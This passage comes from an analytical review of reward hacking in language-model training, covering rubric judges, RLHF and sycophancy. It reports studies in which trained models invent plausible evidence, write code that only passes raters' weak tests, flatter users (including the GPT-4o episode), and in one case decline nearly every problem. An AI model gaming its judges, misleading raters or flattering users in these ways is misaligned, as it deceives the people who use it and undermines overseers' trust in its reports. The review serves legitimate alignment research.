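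Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that such distortion is unavoidable. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to evaluation, and that it divides a finite budget of effort. The system's behaviour follows a mixture of the reward, with share $\lambda$, and the developer's true goals, with share $1-\lambda$. An evaluated dimension gets the weight $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$, where $r_i$ is its weight in the reward and $w_i$ is its true importance. An unevaluated dimension gets only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. They then prove that unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than the developer would choose, and usually get less.

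Suppose format and accuracy are equally important, with true weights of 1, but the reward covers only format, with a weight of 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, format gets a weight of 0.95 and accuracy gets 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, format then receives 78% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. This example also contradicts one of the paper's corollaries, which says that a dimension gets too little effort when its reward weight is below its true weight. Format meets that condition but gets too much effort, because accuracy is underweighted even more.

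Wang and Huang measure the shortfall against the ideal allocation, not against the system before training, so their main result is compatible with accuracy improving throughout. They assume a fixed budget and don't show that language models have one. They also accept that effort on an evaluated dimension can benefit a related unevaluated one.

Another of Wang and Huang's propositions concerns systems that use tools, where each tool adds a dimension of quality and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, a system with ten tools has at least 55 dimensions and one with a hundred has at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. These percentages ignore how much each dimension matters. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score doesn't solve the problem, because it gives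 feedback on only one dimension. But a rubric total is also a single score, and it can reward every criterion that raises it.

### What a language model has instead of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result for independent tasks carries over only loosely to rubric training, partly because a policy, unlike a worker, doesn't get tired or dislike risk. The incentive also weakens for a different reason. In their model, the worker responds fully to a given pay rate however noisy the measure is, but the employer sets a lower rate when there is more noise, to limit the risk premium. In rubric training, poor detection itself weakens the incentive, even if nobody lowers the criterion's weight.

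The result for competing tasks requires a cost that the tasks share, but not risk aversion. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best for their contractor even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Several things could serve as that shared cost in a language model.

Progress on visible criteria may harm the others when they compete for space. In an answer of limited length about insulin, a paragraph that earns points for completeness may displace a more useful one, and added detail almost always makes an answer less concise. But length does not explain every trade-off. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training made answers less appropriate, for example by missing the right triage decision, and that cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. It attributes the decline to adding up the criteria, which lets a policy make up for a bad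 decision with points earned elsewhere. This explains how the total can rise despite worse decisions, but it doesn't fully explain why the decisions got worse, since good ones would also have earned points.

A model's abilities can also link criteria. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies developers who steer language models through prompts. In its analysis, some language models cannot avoid hallucinations without getting worse at something else. More computing power at the time of answering scales up what a model can produce, but does not change which balances between qualities a reward can bring about. If that carried over to training, longer answers or more reasoning would not by themselves restore a neglected criterion.

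Limited training steps are a weaker candidate, because they can leave accuracy behind but give it no reason to fall.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model looks most like an effort cost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty's coefficient as a price on moving away from that model. But a fixed coefficient does not make criteria compete. If format and accuracy are unrelated in the starting model's answers, the penalties for shifting them add up, as when $C_{12}$ is zero, so a bigger reward for format has no effect on accuracy. A fixed limit on total drift would make them compete, because a larger change in format would leave less room for a change in accuracy.

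### Criteria that rise or fall together

Training can also harm a criterion when no resource is scarce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a formula for how the average of any property $g$ of the answers changes when training with a drift penalty reaches its optimum:

$$E_{\text{after}}[g] - E_{\text{before}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{before}}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{E_{\text{before}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

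Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Performance on a criterion that the judge ignores therefore rises if higher-reward answers already tend to satisfy it better, and falls if they tend to satisfy it less well.

The table applies the formula to the insulin question, again with effective weights of 0.45 for format and 0.10 for accuracy. The inputs are hypothetical. Half the starting answers are neat and half are accurate, but the overlap between the two groups varies. The columns use $\beta = 4$ and $\beta = 10$.

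| Starting answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy when format reaches 84–88% | Accuracy when format reaches 98–99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of neat and 70% of muddled ones are accurate | 50% | 45% | 54% |
| Format and accuracy are unrelated | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| 70% of neat and 30% of muddled ones are accurate | 50% | 73% | 86% |

In the first row, where the correlation between format and accuracy is −0.4, accuracy falls at first even though the judge rewards it. With a small $\beta$, this happens whenever the correlation is below about −0.22, which is minus the ratio of the two effective weights. A perfect judge would give the two criteria equal effective weights, which would move the threshold to −1, so accuracy could not fall. Poor detection can therefore turn an improvement into a decline, but only when the criteria are negatively correlated.

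Accuracy later recovers because some of the starting answers are both neat and accurate, and these earn the highest average reward. As the penalty weakens, training increasingly favours them. If the model could not write such answers, accuracy would keep falling as format improved. A decline partway through training could therefore be temporary or permanent, depending on whether the model can write neat, accurate answers.

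The same answer often does well on some criteria and badly on others. *CoCA* (2026) compared the overall advantage of each answer with the credit it earned on individual criteria. In 54.6% of medical cases and 50.4% of science cases, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the advantage. But with many criteria per answer, at least one such mismatch is likely even if the criteria are unrelated, so these figures don't show that improving one criterion makes another worse in half of all cases.

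## Which criteria do judges detect well, and which badly?

In the worked example, the judge had a gain of 0.90 on format and 0.20 on accuracy. Researchers can check whether real judges have such a large gap between criteria by having them score a fixed set of answers, which requires no training. The best test would use answers whose true quality is already known, so that researchers could calculate the gain directly. Most studies instead report how often a judge agrees with people or with other judges, which depends on more than how well the judge detects a criterion.

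### What human raters notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including refusals, repetition, bad formatting and false statements. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. A second group rated the same texts' overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important.

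Hosking and colleagues collected extra annotations for 200 pairs of texts to see how consistent the error checks were. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. They attribute the difference to effort, since a refusal is obvious while checking facts takes work.

They then used a regression to predict the second group's overall ratings from the errors that the first group had marked. Refusals lowered the ratings most, while false statements and misreadings of the prompt lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the regression could hardly have detected their effect.

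The low weight on factuality doesn't prove that raters overlooked false statements, since they may have noticed them but cared less about them than about refusals. The weight could also be low because the first group often marked the wrong texts as false, which would weaken the link between marked errors and ratings even if the second group punished every real error.

A further experiment gives clearer evidence that judges misperceive errors. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models write assertively or hesitantly, and collected 1,500 new texts. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for hesitant ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in hesitant texts than in ordinary ones,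 probably because the hesitant texts were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers marked more errors in them. The researchers accept that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

A policy could exploit this bias. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other tested models with similar quality ratings. One of those models, Command 52B, was trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models also differ in size, data and developer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

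### How closely model judges match people

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 compare model judges with people on named criteria.

- Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested ways to make a model write about a chosen concept or avoid toxic language. An open model, OLMo2-32B, scored the results from 0 to 2, and the researchers scored a sample themselves.
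- Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models mark 1,994 answers against a reference answer. Three trained annotators did the same.
- Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, altered single facts stored in language models and then asked questions that depended on them. Both people and the model DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 100 of the answers.
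- Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, compared a small judge, Qwen3-8B, with expert ratings of news summaries. The figures below come from runs in which each criterion had its own prompt.
- Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three senior law students and three leading models to assess GPT-5.4's reasoning about human rights cases, using the court's own reasoning as a guide.

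The statistics in the table measure different things. Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and its linear version gives partial credit for near misses. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but ρ uses only their rank order.

| Study | Criterion | What the judge could compare with | Statistic | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues | Toxic content removed | Nothing | Linear κ | 0.86 |
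| | Chosen concept present | The concept's name | Linear κ | 0.78 |
| | Fluency | Nothing | Linear κ | 0.62 |
| | Follows the instruction | The instruction | Linear κ | 0.46 |
| Han and colleagues | Accuracy | A reference answer | Cohen's κ | 0.81 (best judge) |
| Ye and colleagues | Factuality | The altered fact | Pearson's r | 0.88 |
| | Fluency | Nothing | Pearson's r | 0.86 |
| Darshan and Divekar | Consistency with the article | The article | Spearman's ρ | 0.36 |
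| | Fluency | Nothing | Spearman's ρ | 0.35 |
| | Coherence | Nothing | Spearman's ρ | 0.34 |
| | Relevance | The article | Spearman's ρ | 0.17 |
| Raina and colleagues | Legal step present | The court's reasoning | Raw agreement | 96–98% |
| | Comprehensiveness | The court's reasoning | Spearman's ρ | 0.16–0.33 |
| | Conciseness | The court's reasoning | Spearman's ρ | 0.23–0.28 |

### Surface against depth, or checkable against uncheckable?

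People often expect judges to detect surface qualities such as format and fluency well, and deeper ones such as accuracy badly. One example from a legal exam supports this. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models draft a ruling for the exam that admits members to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official examiners and GPT-4o graded the drafts using the same criteria. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave all three drafts 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28. For language, the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, while GPT-4o gave each 8.

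Even here, the judge missed some visible faults. The weakest draft lacked a complete header and signatures, and the examiners gave its construction 1 point out of 20, while GPT-4o gave it 15. The exam shows how badly a judge can fail on substance, but it covered only three drafts and one judge from an older generation of models, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

The table doesn't show that judges consistently detect surface qualities better than deeper ones. The judge in the study by Ye and colleagues tracked people slightly better on factuality than on fluency, and Darshan and Divekar's judge did about as well on factual consistency as on fluency. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also contradicts that ranking. It showed 50,013 pairs of answers to 21 model judges and asked which answer in each pair had more of each of 87 qualities.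 When two judges both gave a stable verdict, they agreed 94% of the time on level of detail and 88% on whether the final answer was correct, but only 77% on conciseness and 73% on readability. These figures measure agreement between models, which may share the same mistakes.

How well a judge detects a criterion may depend more on having something to check the answer against than on how deep the criterion is. The factuality result from Ye and colleagues fits this idea. In one of their examples, they altered a model so that the musician Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia instead of London, then asked which food his home city was famous for. The judge's rubric gave high marks to answers that reasoned from the new fact and 0 to those that relied on the old one. So "factuality" meant consistency with the altered fact, and a true answer about London would fail.

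The altered fact therefore served as a reference answer, but this may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues describe the spread of scores for only one set of answers. In that set, 57% scored the maximum on factuality and 24% scored zero, while fluency scores were mostly high. Correlations tend to be larger when scores are spread widely, so factuality had an advantage even if the judge detected both criteria equally well. With 100 answers, the difference between 0.88 and 0.86 could also easily be due to chance.

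Han and colleagues, who always gave their judges a reference answer, provide stronger support. Their trained annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.80, and half of the 54 models came close to that level or slightly exceeded it. A version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model Mahmoud and colleagues found so lenient on medical rubrics, reached 0.78.

A reference is not enough when using it takes judgment. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it marked the Polish drafts, and the judges in the human rights study had the court's reasoning. Comparing two answers to a factual question is mostly matching, but a legal argument can be sound even if it differs from the reference, or wrong even if it resembles it. Small differences are also easy to miss, as with the overreaching scientific claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. None of these studies tested the same judge on the same answers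 with and without a reference, so the conclusion that checkability matters is inferred from comparing different tasks.

If it is right, a rubric for the insulin question can make parts of accuracy easy to detect. A judge can easily check whether an answer warns that insulin may cause low blood sugar. Checking that the answer contains no false statements is much harder, because the judge must examine every sentence without knowing which one might be wrong. Using the label "accuracy" for both criteria hides this difference.

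### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement between a judge and human raters often has causes other than poor perception, such as a vague criterion. This happened with instruction following in the study by Macocco and colleagues. Asked to "explain a belief", a model would sometimes explain what a belief is, and the judge accepted this while the human raters wanted a particular belief. In 176 cases the judge gave 2 points and the human rater gave 1. Counting these as agreements raises exact agreement from 69% to 84%, about the same as for fluency and for the presence of the concept. The judge identified what the answers contained but interpreted the criterion differently. A policy would still learn the judge's interpretation, so clearer wording would help more than a more perceptive judge.

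Another possibility is that violations are rare. The table below compares a good judge with a useless one. The good judge passes 90% of the answers that satisfy a criterion and 10% of those that don't, so its Youden's index is always 0.8. The useless judge passes everything, so its index is 0.

| Answers that satisfy the criterion | Good judge: agreement with the truth | Good judge: κ | Useless judge: agreement with the truth | Useless judge: κ |
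|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.43 | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.14 | 99% | 0 |

The good judge's κ falls from 0.80 to 0.14 although it detects the criterion equally well in every row. Raw agreement has the opposite problem and favours the useless judge once violations become rare. Raina and colleagues' study shows both problems. The law students agreed with each other 97% of the time on whether GPT-5.4 had included each legal step, but their κ was only 0.14. They found the steps present in about 98% of cases, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have matched them about as well as the three models did.

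Gwet's AC1 avoids the collapse that affects κ, but it can be high for rare errors even when raters mark them at random. In the second experiment by Hosking and colleagues, models refused 3.5% of requests when they had no special instructions. Two raters who each marked a random 3.5% of texts as refusals would have an AC1 of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 reported for real raters in the first experiment. If refusals were as rare in that experiment, the 0.94 is weak evidence that the raters detected them. The regression is better evidence, because random marks could not have predicted a different group's ratings.

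People may also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. On comprehensiveness, the law students scored only 0.09 on Krippendorff's α, another measure of agreement beyond chance. The three model judges agreed more with each other, with an α of 0.41, but their ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a pattern common to models rather than human judgment.

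The students' average is itself a noisy target, however. If we treat α as an ordinary reliability coefficient, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average of three raters:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a perfect judge could then be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is more than two thirds of that ceiling, while Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is a third. The models may share a bias, or they may detect real differences more consistently than the students do. The student ratings are too noisy for us to tell which.

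Judges sometimes disagree only about how strict to be. On conciseness, Claude Opus 4.7 gave scores about half a point lower than the students did on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave scores almost half a point higher. This lowered the agreement between judges to an α of 0.08. Such a difference matters little for training if it is the same for every answer.

Judges can also agree on the qualities of two answers but disagree about how much each quality matters. In one case from Cao and colleagues, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout answers was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight found the first more insightful. A broad criterion such as readability may divide judges in the same way, because each judge has to weigh sentence length, layout and vocabulary to give a single score.

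### How an overall impression spills into separate scores

Judges don't always rate each criterion separately, although this section has so far treated their scores as separate observations. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing raters texts that a model had written for a different prompt. These texts should have lost marks for relevance but not for factuality, because raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters did mark them down for relevance, and left their scores for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find errors.

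In this test, the spill-over mainly affected scores for qualities that take effort to check, rather than visible ones. The same could happen with the insulin answers. Suppose a neat layout makes the judge ten percentage points more likely to pass an answer on accuracy, whether or not it is accurate. With the weights from the worked example, the reward for a neat layout rises from 0.45 to 0.50, because part of the weight that the developer assigned to accuracy now rewards layout. The reward for being accurate stays at 0.10.

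First impressions can mislead experts too. The Polish examiners initially thought the drafts looked legally correct, and changed their minds only after reading them closely. Their totals ranged from 8 to 37 out of 100, while GPT-4o's ranged only from 85 to 90. GPT-4o may have marked substance by how much the drafts looked like legal documents, although simple leniency would produce similar totals.

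Results from Cao and colleagues may show the same effect in model judges. When two judges preferred the same answer overall, they agreed 87% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate. When they preferred different answers, this fell to 64%. For verbosity, the figures were 94% and 93%. The judges' overall preferences might have influenced their accuracy verdicts, even though the researchers asked about each quality separately. But disagreements about accuracy could also have led the judges to prefer different answers.

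Instructions for different criteria can also interfere with each other when a model judge receives them in one prompt. Darshan and Divekar optimised a separate prompt for each of their four criteria, then combined the best instructions for each into one prompt. The average correlation with experts fell from 0.305 to 0.220. For factual consistency, it fell from 0.363 to 0.105, below the 0.256 reached with a generic prompt that only asked for ratings from 1 to 5. For relevance, it rose from 0.168 to 0.257. These results come from one small judge, but they suggest that how well a judge detects a criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt.

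## Did training on human preferences favour what raters notice?

Hosking and colleagues found that raters struggle to spot factual errors and mistake assertiveness for accuracy. If so, a policy trained on raters' preferences should become convincing faster than it becomes correct. Several teams have looked for this effect by comparing models before and after RLHF. The best-known comparisons, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old, and later work has weakened some of their conclusions.

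### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every unit test for the problem (34 on average).

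The training rewards only approximated correctness. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they first watched raters check code. The raters wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

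After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students judged outputs from both versions of each model, without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes per reading question, during which they could see the passage, and ten minutes per program. They could run the programs on their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions. In the table, the false positive rate covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

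| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. About half of the reading answers were correct, so Youden's index for the raters is about one minus twice their error rate. It fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward and from about 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific reward. The negative value means that raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

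The raters were still careful, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests for them. But the errors had become harder to find. On reading questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence, and it argued consistently for a wrong option where the original model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to spot.

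Wen and colleagues also trained the models with the true verdicts as the reward, so little changed except the judge. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. On reading questions, raters often found this model's arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, because the reward covered only the choice of option, not the explanation.

### What the reward model could not see

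Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the reading experiment's code and reported a serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models were given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The policy was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, and GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from that excerpt. In the reruns, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

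Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but removed the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward.

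Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that many companies also have to shorten their inputs.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it bears on the claim about detectability. A reward model without the passage can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it can distinguish a fluent argument from a confused one, and training improved what it could detect. The repair does not show that the reward model's lack of information was the cause, because it also gave the policy the information it needed to answer. The run with true verdicts suggests that the policy's own lack of information was not the whole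 problem. If that run used the same shortened passages, the policy could still have learned something about correctness that it did not learn from the reward models.

The programming result is more robust. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

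### How much of the reward was length?

Length is the easiest quality of an answer to see. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from writing longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, grouped the answers by length, and checked whether reward still rose among answers of similar length. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

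| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates measure how often language models simulating human raters preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. A reward that contained no information about accuracy, relevance or clarity did about as well as one learned from preferences.

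These simulated raters may have favoured long answers themselves, but this does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the learned-reward model's answers, and won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text (141 tokens) but no improvement. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the trained model's answers became more descriptive instead. Longer answers can also be better, so some of the gain may have been real.

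Only the WebGPT preferences came from people employed to rate answers, and those preferences leaned slightly towards the longer answer. The reward model magnified this tendency, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The reward model had apparently learned little from the data besides length. A subtle quality can therefore get lost in RLHF either because raters overlook it or because they notice it but the reward model fails to learn it from their choices.

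This result comes from small reward models from 2023, and a better reward model might recover more from the same ratings. Rubric rewards, like preference training, can also produce longer answers.

### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user is also easy to see, and users tend to like it. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer human raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. No feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

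That analysis can't separate what raters noticed from what they valued, since a rater may know that an answer is wrong and still like it for being agreeable. Sharma and colleagues came closer to testing detection in another experiment, which used 266 common misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who believed one of these misconceptions. One answer agreed persuasively and the other explained the mistake. Crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The sycophantic answers agreed with the user, not the crowdworkers, who had no internet access. When crowdworkers chose a sycophantic answer, they probably hadn't recognised which answer was true. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score from a preference model, which is a reward model trained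 on comparisons.

The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. The explanation may have made the truth easier to recognise, or just made the answer more detailed.

The most informative comparison changed only the judge. A model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt, and a judge picked the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by the Claude 2 preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge that always preferred the truth. The preference model therefore often passed over truthful answers that were available. However, both judges were choosing among finished answers, and training may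 not have the same effect.

The results for training were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

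*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open model families at each stage of training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Models had already reached at least 92% of their later score after supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers. The largest late increase came after preference training had ended, when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

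Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. In 13 versions of open models, the tendency to adopt a claim in the prompt was present before any fine-tuning. The tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objected mostly appeared later, but supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce it. Preference training then reduced this second tendency in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, places the origin of both behaviours earlier, usually before post-training.

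These findings suggest that a model's sycophancy doesn't prove that raters taught it to be sycophantic. But human preferences may still contribute. Yang and colleagues found that, in all three model families, preferred answers were closer than rejected ones to the models' internal representation of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from stronger models that had undergone preference training, so the data may already have reflected raters' preferences. And the models studied were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

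### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

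If that account is right, weight mattered more than detectability in this case. Nothing suggests that the primary reward had become worse at recognising flattery. It had less influence on the total because another signal favoured flattery. In a hypothetical case, the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than honest ones, and user ratings score them 0.3 higher. Training would then discourage flattery if user ratings had less than 40% of the combined weight, and encourage it if they had more. A developer could cross that threshold without making any single change that looked dangerous.

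Users may still have missed faults in the answers they rated. A patient who is afraid of needles might give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports putting off insulin, and may not learn for months that the advice was bad. Unlike paid raters, users are also the people being flattered. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between the two groups. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in practice, but doubt that Wen and colleagues showed it for paid raters.

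OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the positive numbers. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the user-feedback reward.

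### When a rating expresses no stable preference

All these interpretations assume that raters have preferences to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently months later. Others form a preference on the spot, and the wording or order of the options can sway it. Raters may also understand a criterion differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

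Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise, the averages should have moved much less. The remaining raters could still be wrong, since consistent ratings can be biased.

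If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, RLHF might also neglect a quality such as emotional support because raters have no settled view of what good support is, and so can't reliably reward it. A more perceptive judge would not help. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. Their argument also applies less to factual accuracy, since a statement about insulin is true or false whatever raters prefer.

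Raters' working conditions could also bias their judgments. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress changes what raters reward. A bias that many raters share would remain after their ratings are averaged, and checks of agreement between raters wouldn't reveal it. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data yet.

### Giving correctness its own reward

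The studies by Wen, Singhal and Sharma and their colleagues can show a policy drifting towards what pleases raters. They can't show that it drifts because some qualities are easier to detect, since a single preference score has no explicit criteria. Separate feedback on each quality at least shows how raters judged accuracy itself.

*Fine-grained* feedback was an early attempt at this. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) points out that raters find it difficult to compare two long answers when each contains several kinds of error. Raters can instead mark which part of an answer has which problem, and developers can build the reward from those marks. A false sentence about storing insulin would then count against the answer directly, even if the rater liked the rest of it.

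Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, tried a more elaborate version on programming problems. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to flag the program as wrong. Training distinguishes several outcomes, including correct programs, errors the auditor catches, errors it misses, and refusals.

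Their theory resembles the idea of effective weight. Let $p$ be the probability of an audit, $r_A$ the reward for an answer that passes or escapes audit, $r_M$ the reward for an error that an audit reveals, and $\Omega$ the extra benefit of giving a persuasive wrong answer. Being right pays only if

$$p\,(r_A - r_M) > \Omega$$

Suppose $r_A - r_M$ is 1 and audits catch one error in five. Then a wrong answer increases the solver's expected reward whenever its persuasiveness adds more than 0.2. The developer can restore the incentive to answer correctly by auditing more often or raising the penalty. But if the auditor is also learning, a higher penalty can leave it with less to gain from checking, because the solver makes fewer errors, and errors can then return. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training and keep those that lead to the best mix of outcomes.

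With Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced hallucinations in code by as much as 52% compared with the best alternative tested. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, it reduced them by 32% compared with a fixed reward for right or wrong answers. When the solver was trained alone, it learned to decline almost every problem, a failure this method avoided. A separate reward for avoiding errors can thus make a model less useful unless the reward for correct answers is large enough to make attempting problems worthwhile.

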